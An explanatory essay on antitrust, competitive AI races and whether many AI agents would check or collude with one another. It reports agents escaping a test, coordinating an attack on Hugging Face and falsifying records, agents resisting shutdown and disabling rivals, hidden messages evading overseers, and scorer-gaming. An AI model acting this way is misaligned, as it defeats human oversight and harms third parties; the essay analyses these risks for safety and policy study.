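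The firms could also agree to be safe. By the patience condition, the threat of going back to cutting would keep them to the agreement if their discount factor were above 0.32 and each could see what the other was doing. But if they can meet to agree on safety, they can also agree on a price. At a price of 6.50, each would earn 30.3, more than they earn from being safe and competing.

### Whether AI developers are in this position

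Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that commercial pressure could drive the leading AI developers into such a race, and that fear of antitrust law may keep them from cooperating to avoid it. His later article, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), adds that each company may think it should keep going because it is more careful than the others. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for a six-month pause. The letter drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused.

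According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that developers have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This is a good argument about harm to the buyer, but it doesn't cover a model that works well for its owner and attacks somebody else's computers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also improve safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them. Those companies then take more interest in the practices. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic's participation also speeds up the race, and he considers even Anthropic's own standards far too low. Competition for staff can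 probably raise standards that are easy to meet, but it is less likely to make a company give up its lead.

### The calls to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

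The proposal that drew the most attention was Amodei's essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued for acting now because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators permanent access much like employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

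He also recognised the legal problem, saying the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies, claiming that these public replies completed an illegal agreement. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", though they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their evidence includes the employees' statement, which was meant to explain why the companies needed help.

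The claim faces at least two difficulties. Publicly praising a proposal is not obviously a commitment to carry it out, and the subscribers may also have to show what they lost. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search. The judge dismissed their claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. Subscribers would similarly struggle to prove what an unreleased model would have done for them.

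### Why a joint pause may be illegal

An agreement to stop developing products is formally an agreement to restrict output, which courts usually treat as illegal per se, like price-fixing. Felstead examines this using a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and the others would stop work on similar models until the first developer had dealt with the danger.

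If each developer decides on its own to stop, they have made no agreement and face little legal risk, but none can be sure the others will stop. A contract to stop together carries the greatest legal risk. As a middle option, each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. This option resembles a hub-and-spoke arrangement with an auditor at the centre instead of a software vendor.

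A pause needs firm commitments, a way to verify them and a penalty for defectors. These are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. The lysine producers used sales quotas as commitments, monthly reports to verify them and a buy-back rule as the penalty.

Safety may not be a defence for competitors who agree to restrict competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, counters that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output. He also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows restrictions that are necessary for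 a legitimate joint project.

The two-firm example supports Lawrence only if a court takes accidents into account. When both firms agree to pay for safety, each sells 7.3 units instead of 8 and customers pay more. A court that looked only at output and price would condemn the agreement, although outsiders gain four times as much as customers lose.

In a European case, by contrast, competition would have helped the people who breathe car exhaust. Several carmakers had worked together on technology for reducing emissions and then agreed not to make their cars cleaner than the law required. The European Commission's fines totaled about $1 billion, according to Clubic.

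### Whether the companies need an exemption

American officials were not keen on an antitrust exemption for AI companies. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He stressed that this was his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any AI company with a concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, their predecessors under President Biden, also thought existing law was sufficient, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports. The EU's top antitrust enforcer said that competition in AI mitigates risk, according to Law360's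 *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the two American antitrust agencies told companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The same reasoning would cover a warning that a model has a dangerous flaw, but not obviously an agreement on when to release the next model.

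Much of the disagreement comes from treating cooperation on safety and a coordinated slowdown as the same activity. OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* (Asianet Newsable) reports that the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety and not a general slowdown. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

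The main argument for an exemption is that companies can't be sure what the law allows. A company that guesses wrong faces years of litigation and triple damages. It can ask the agencies for an opinion beforehand, but Just Security points out that this often takes months. The agencies' general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors no longer apply. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing them, and they later extended the comment deadline to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). New guidelines would still not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that the existing statute on joint research gives only partial protection.

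Opponents fear that the exemption would shelter a cartel. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the request a pretext for building one. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Sacks and Gomez have political and commercial reasons to object, but the two-firm example partly supports them, because the firms would also earn more by fixing prices. An exemption limited to safety would leave price-fixing illegal, but it would give rivals a lawful reason to meet regularly, and an outsider could find it hard to tell whether they had delayed a model for safety or for profit.

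In November antitrust experts answered the same question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Of the seven whose answers were printed, six rejected an exemption, and four of those six wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety. The seventh would accept an exemption or guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so the count is a poor guide to opinion in the profession.

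Existing law is probably enough to let companies share information about dangers, but guidance seems too weak to protect a joint slowdown because it doesn't stop private lawsuits. Felstead's preferred solution, which he thought the least likely in the near term, is for Congress to require every leading developer to stop at a defined level of danger. The companies would then be obeying a law and would not need an agreement. In the example, both firms would welcome such a rule because it raises their profits from 22.0 to 26.9. Regulation can therefore be a good idea even if companies want it for their own benefit, although a rule that small companies can't afford to follow would also keep out competitors.

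Congress has mostly considered narrower measures. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, and sought to attach it to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). A separate House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would apply to developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁶ operations. On 19 November one of its sponsors published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

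At the end of November Amodei published a second essay, which emphasizes legislation more. Its five principles include a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. In a post reproduced by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A company can evidently slow down a little on its own, though six weeks is much less than the year or two he had hoped for. Democrats had won both houses of Congress that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what the party would do about AI.

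### Firms that no longer need people

Besides accidents, competition can push job losses onto outsiders. Suppose the example has no accidents, and the extra cost of 1 per unit pays for human workers, whom software could replace at no cost. A firm that keeps its workers earns 25.0 while a rival that replaces them earns 34.2. If both replace them, each earns 32.0, more than the 26.9 they earned with human staff, so both firms end up better off, unlike in the accident case. Prices also fall, but the workers, who are also customers of some firms, lose out.

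*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could eventually lose their influence over society as competition pushes companies to replace human work with AI. Companies have served human interests partly because they needed people to do the work and buy the products. Governments have also needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. As AI takes over more of this work, companies that rely on it outcompete those that do not, and wages become a smaller share of total income. Businesses then have less reason to produce what ordinary people want and more reason to produce what other AI-run businesses will pay for.

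The usual checks on companies weaken at the same time. A strike is no threat to a company without workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the government. None of this requires a sudden advance in AI, a hostile AI system or collusion. The freedom to buy from another seller is worth little to people without money. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the worst outcome of the same process, in which people cannot afford basic necessities.

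Human demand need not disappear, because the machines' profits belong to shareholders, who can spend dividends as other people spend wages. But many people own little or no capital. Owners also have to be able to control what they own, which becomes harder if AI systems make all the decisions and no shareholder can judge them. Competition also works against generous dividends. If capital earns 10 per cent a year, a company that reinvests all its profit will be about ten times as large after 50 years as one that started at the same size and paid out half. The reinvested money still belongs to the first company's shareholders, but only for as long as the law lets them take it out.

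Taxes could spread the income more widely. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such policies could deal with poverty, but they are less certain to preserve people's influence, because people would rely on the government for income while it no longer needed their work. As a rough parallel, Norway and the Gulf monarchies have both shared oil money with their citizens, but only Norwegians can vote out a government that stops doing so.

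*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That assumption may be wrong, because people who were losing their jobs could still vote for some time, and could use their votes to tax or restrict the companies responsible. Kulveit and colleagues don't consider the outcome inevitable either, and call for regulation and international coordination to prevent it.

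The law could also require human owners and directors to remain responsible for what a company does. This would help most while they still understood the business. A director who approves every recommendation because she can't evaluate any of them satisfies the rule without controlling the company. A firm that hired directors who could evaluate recommendations and reject bad ones would have costs that its rivals avoided.

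## Whether many AI agents would check one another

AI-run firms could push people aside without coordinating. Coordination between AI systems is a separate danger, and the history of firms gives some reason for hope about it. Corporations don't share the public's goals, yet rivals and the law have kept most of them within bounds. AI systems may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals that conflict with those of the people they are meant to serve. If there are many such systems and none trusts the others, they might also contain one another.

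The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a similar argument in a draft paper. They imagine that each powerful AI system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system ends up in control, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many systems share control, about a tenth of them will have humanity's values, and people may also be able to join coalitions with the rest, as small states do. They tentatively conclude that many systems are safer than one, unless the systems keep fighting and people die as bystanders.

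How much safer people are with many systems than with one depends on how many aligned systems they need as allies. If each of 50 systems independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 99.5 per cent. The chance that at least five are is 57 per cent, and the chance that at least ten are is only about 2 per cent, which is lower than the 10 per cent chance with a single system. If the 50 are copies of one model, they are presumably all aligned or all misaligned, so the chance is 10 per cent however many allies people need.

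The hope also assumes that several systems survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AI systems, the first of which tries to disable the second as soon as it can. It succeeds if

$$AT < LT + DT$$

where *AT* is the time it needs to prepare an attack, *LT* is how far the second system lags behind it, and *DT* is the time the second needs to prepare a defence. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10, the second system survives a lag of 15 days but not one of 25. A company that wants to get rid of a rival has to deal with merger law and the police, and the model has no equivalent of either.

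### Drexler's case that collusion can be made to fail

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can get safe results from AI systems they don't trust. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes dividing large tasks so that no one system controls them. Some systems would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find fault with them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and other systems would monitor the work and report to people. He points out that large human organisations already work in much the same way.

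Under this arrangement, a deceptive plan gets through only if none of the systems that could expose it reports it. Drexler lists conditions that make such collusion easier or harder, and most have counterparts in the research on pricing.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Evidence from pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many have to | Collusion usually weakens with more sellers, but at different numbers for different models |
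| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | German petrol margins rose only where every local station had adopted the software |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They differ, or have opposed goals | Different goals or information lowered prices, but different AI providers did not reliably do so |
| Any system can contact any other | Information passes through a few fixed channels | Prices often rose with no messages at all |
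| They deal with each other repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision stands alone and is hard to observe | Hiding rivals' prices helped, but some programs with no concern for the future still kept prices high |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack this knowledge | No separate test |

Drexler argues that the middle column takes little extra effort to achieve, because good engineering leads there anyway. A developer who wants reliable answers will ask several different systems and have others criticise the results. The developer will also tell each system only what it needs for its task, and use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier tasks, so one system can't later punish another for having exposed it.

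This was easier to believe about systems that only answer questions. Companies now sell agents that run for days, keep notes and work in teams, because such agents are more useful. Those features belong in the left-hand column, so a company that followed Drexler's advice would have to drop some features its customers pay for.

The diversity of the critics matters more than their number. Suppose ten critics each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a bad plan. If they work independently, the plan gets past all ten about 3 per cent of the time. But if in one case out of five they share a blind spot or a willingness to keep quiet, it gets through about 22 per cent of the time, and adding more critics of the same sort can't bring that below 20 per cent.

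### Why capable systems might ally anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity, disputed Drexler's argument. He considers it hubris to think that people could arrange for 20 far more intelligent systems to betray each other if all 20 would do better by cooperating. The systems would not need similar goals to cooperate. Two systems with unrelated goals might both rather remove people from control and toss a coin for the world than wait for people to switch them both off. Only systems with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from an alliance, and he doubts that current training methods could produce such a pair.

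Human cartels struggle because their members can't enforce a secret agreement in court. Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to cooperate without a court. Each could work out how the others reason, and cooperate with those it predicts will cooperate in return. People couldn't take part because they can't predict the systems well enough to cooperate on the same condition.

Yudkowsky accepts that developers might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but asks what those systems could achieve before somebody builds stronger ones. Drexler answers that they could design and test defences, so that the stronger systems arrive in a world that is already hard to attack. Yudkowsky also dislikes the idea of AI systems watching each other, because they would have to become good at reasoning about deception.

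Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, and that general remarks about smart entities don't amount to one. He is right that Yudkowsky has not shown that every arrangement would fail. But anyone who relies on an arrangement for safety needs evidence that it works, and a list of conditions that tend to disrupt collusion doesn't prove that a particular arrangement will prevent it.

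*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches Yudkowsky's conclusion with a more familiar argument. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The essay argues that hostile AGIs could cooperate as hostile powers have often cooperated against a weaker party, simply by talking to each other more than to it. In its view, they would not need the more exotic methods it also describes, such as inspecting each other's code and then building a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of all their goals.

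In the essay's main example, two industrial nations that hate each other both want a tribe's land. The tribe makes one of them a good offer of help against the other. But that nation meets with its enemy far more often than with the tribe. At any of these meetings, it can use the tribe's offer as a bargaining chip, and eventually the enemy learns of the offer and makes a better one. This can happen without either nation being loyal to the other or bearing the tribe any malice.

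Colonial history doesn't always fit this pattern. Britain and France fought each other in North America, each with Native allies. This is only a limited comfort, since the alliances did not save the allies' land. A commenter on the essay objects that partly aligned AI systems would side with people, as democracies sided with each other in the Second World War. They might, but only if some systems are partly aligned while others are not, which again requires that they not all share the same faults.

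A small example shows how much trust an alliance would need. Suppose that *n* systems will each gain 10 from a scheme if all of them keep quiet. If any of them reports it, those that report gain 1 and those that kept quiet lose 10. Each system thinks that any other will keep quiet with probability *s*, independently of the rest. Keeping quiet then pays if

$$10\,s^{\,n-1} - 10\left(1-s^{\,n-1}\right) \;\ge\; 1$$

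Each system has to be 55 per cent sure of the other if there are two, and 97 per cent sure of every other if there are 20, which is why Drexler wants large numbers. But if the scheme is worth 1,000 to each system instead of 10, 20 systems need to be only 79 per cent sure of one another. If the systems can verify each other's intentions, or are copies that will all make the same choice, *s* is close to 1 and the number of systems hardly matters.

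People could make reporting a scheme the best choice in every case by offering a reward worth more than the scheme. That is easy if the scheme would add a few cents to the price of a drink, but it is hard to see what reward would be large enough if the scheme would give its members control of the economy.

### Collusion without a temptation to cheat

Systems that don't collude can still be unsafe. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) divide the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate although people would want them to. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways people don't want.

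Hammond and colleagues' definition is much wider than the economic one because it also includes groups of agents whose interests coincide and whose shared aim is harmful. Such a group lacks the main weakness of a price cartel, because none of its members would gain by cheating.

Hammond and colleagues also expect the line between explicit and tacit collusion to blur. Agents with a common origin might act together without sending any message, or agents might hide messages in ordinary text. In one experiment they describe, which used models now long out of date, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5. The success rate rose when the communicating models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked, as copies of one model often would if a different model watched them. An overseer of the same kind might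 be better at spotting the messages but also more inclined to let them pass.

An AI model may even misbehave more when another AI oversees it than when a person does. Hammond and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on documents that mentioned ways of manipulating language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly. It tried to trick the scorer in 4 per cent of cases when the supposed scorer was another language model, and in none when it was a person. They conclude that few researchers have checked whether safety schemes built on mutual oversight can withstand collusion, although some, including Drexler, think collusion will be easy to prevent.

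If AI agents could make binding commitments or prove their intentions to each other, they could avoid many damaging conflicts. This proposed remedy could also make collusion easier, because agents could use the same tools to guarantee a secret agreement against the people they work for. Most of the work on these tools is still theoretical, according to Hammond and colleagues.

### Two incidents among agents of the same kind

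The largest known case of unwanted cooperation between AI agents is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of their hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks, and they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

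The agents did very little to check each other. Of the 533 that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, often recognising that the attack was outside their task. METR mentions one agent that stayed out because it judged the activity malicious, though staying out is not the same as reporting it. METR did not notice any agents leaving the common work to others, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the group. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

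METR's findings are a reason not to rely on large numbers of agents to check one another. But they don't test Drexler's design, because the agents were instances of the same or similar models, had much the same objective and weren't assigned to watch each other. They also don't confirm Yudkowsky's prediction that systems with different goals will strike a bargain, because these agents had little to bargain over. The data cover only agents that took part in the communication, so they don't show how the others would have behaved. Those that took part often cooperated clumsily. They raised false alarms, impersonated each other by accident and sometimes ignored requests to wait.

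A smaller incident points the other way. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document about the model's testing, describes agents working separately on mathematics problems. A faulty set-up sometimes put several in the same workspace, where they had to share files and limited access to computing services. Many of the agents shut down others that were using the same resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves.

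So copies of one model don't always cooperate. But Anthropic observed this only once, and the agents may not have understood whom they were fighting, since some wrongly blamed an automatic safety filter for the shutdowns. This also wasn't the kind of check people need, because an agent that shuts down a competitor for computing time protects only its own interests.

The two incidents may have differed because the agents had different things to share. A discovery about a test stays just as useful to an agent after it tells the others, but computing time that one agent uses is unavailable to the rest. Two cases are too few to tell whether this explanation is right.

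### The conditions that made antitrust enforcement work

The law could punish the lysine cartel because one of its members talked to investigators, its meetings left evidence, the penalties hurt its members, and the cartel did not control the officials. AI systems could weaken each of these conditions, though they would also make some of an investigator's work easier.

Mark Whitacre informed on ADM because his interests had diverged from the company's. Copies of one model have no such private interests unless their tasks or instructions create them. Leniency programmes would also lose their effect, because copies that expect to make the same choice need not worry that another will confess first. Anthropic reports that in certain puzzles Mythos 5 follows causal decision theory less often than earlier models did. Under that theory, an agent considers only what its choice will cause and ignores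 what the choice reveals about how similar agents will choose. A model that does not follow it might cooperate with its copies even when it could gain by betraying them.

Different models might still break their agreements with each other, but not if each could verify what the others were going to do. Fast retaliation also makes breaking an agreement less attractive, as it does among petrol stations, and AI systems could respond within a second.

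On the other hand, an enforcer could stage a conspiracy for a model a thousand times to see whether it would talk, which isn't possible with a company's executives. The enforcer would then learn something about every copy of the model. The method fails if the model can recognise a staged conspiracy, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 can often identify a test when asked to. Developers would also have to want their models to report misconduct, but Anthropic's system card lists as a concern that Mythos 5 still has some tendency to blow the whistle on organisations engaged in extreme misuse.

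Investigators may have more evidence about AI agents than they had about human cartels. The FBI needed an informant with a tape recorder, whereas OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and how they had reasoned. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. These reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that OpenAI had been testing, so they were not independent, though there is no sign that the model covered anything up. About 7 per cent of the records contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, all on a small scale as far as METR could see.

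If copies of an AI agent reach the same harmful decision separately, there will be no agreement to find in the records. Courts already have this problem with independent pricing programs. Systems that can verify each other would also leave less evidence, since they would not need the meetings and sales reports that the lysine producers used.

Penalties work on people and companies because they have something to lose, but an agent that will stop running in an hour has very little to lose. In the OpenAI test, the agents that others recruited for risky experiments were often near the end of their allotted work or convinced they had already failed. A developer could threaten to retrain or withdraw the whole model, but every copy would then have a reason to hide what any of the others had done. Governments can still fine the company that runs the agents, which should give the company a strong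 reason to control them if it can.

Punishment also takes time, and a penalty imposed years later is little use against harm that nobody can reverse. The lysine investigation was slow, but the harm in the meantime was only financial. The OpenAI agents went from the first message on their main message board to the attack in less than three days.

The comparison with firms is weakest on enforcement, because a sufficiently capable group of AI systems might deceive officials, persuade them to look elsewhere or break into their computers. The lysine producers had no way to disable the FBI. In July people still had the advantage, but not a large one. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, but agents in the next round of tests had created new ones by the end of 8 July. Hugging Face shut out the remaining attackers on 13 July, but most of the leading agents had already stopped running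 by then, for reasons METR could not establish.

An enforcer could use its own AI systems, as in Drexler's design. These would have to be as capable as the systems they watched and unlikely to side with them. If a handful of companies supply all the most capable models, it may be hard to find an auditor unrelated to every system it audits.

### What pricing can tell about the disagreement

Drexler and his critics disagree about whether systems that look different would act differently. The pricing experiments give some support to Drexler's emphasis on opposed roles and limited information over mere variety. But the experimenters gave the agents their goals. If training leaves models from different companies with a similar unwanted goal, assigning them opposed roles may not stop them from working together, and no pricing experiment has tested this.

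They also disagree about whether AI systems could trust each other. In simulated businesses, agents that agreed on prices soon broke their promises. This seems to support Drexler, but those agents could rely only on promises and were far less capable than the systems Yudkowsky has in mind. So far, more capable models have not consistently been better at colluding, and it would be rash to extend any trend to systems that can outwit their overseers.

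Many pricing programs kept prices high without a bargain or an effective threat, because none of them tried anything else. Neither side emphasises this possibility, but the pricing evidence supports it most strongly. A group of AI critics could fail in the same way. If they have learned that approving plans is usually safe, they might keep approving them without any conspiracy for people to find.

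Another disagreement is about how many defectors it takes to stop a harmful scheme. One seller that cuts its price can break a cartel when products are identical, and a single objection would block a plan that needs every critic's approval. But many harmful acts don't need unanimity. For example, the agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face did not prevent it.

Customers have some protection from a cartel even without negotiating with it, because they can refuse to buy. People have similar leverage over AI systems as long as the systems depend on them for electricity, computer chips and permission to run. If the systems could get all of these without people, they might still compete with each other, but competition would no longer give any of them a reason to serve people.
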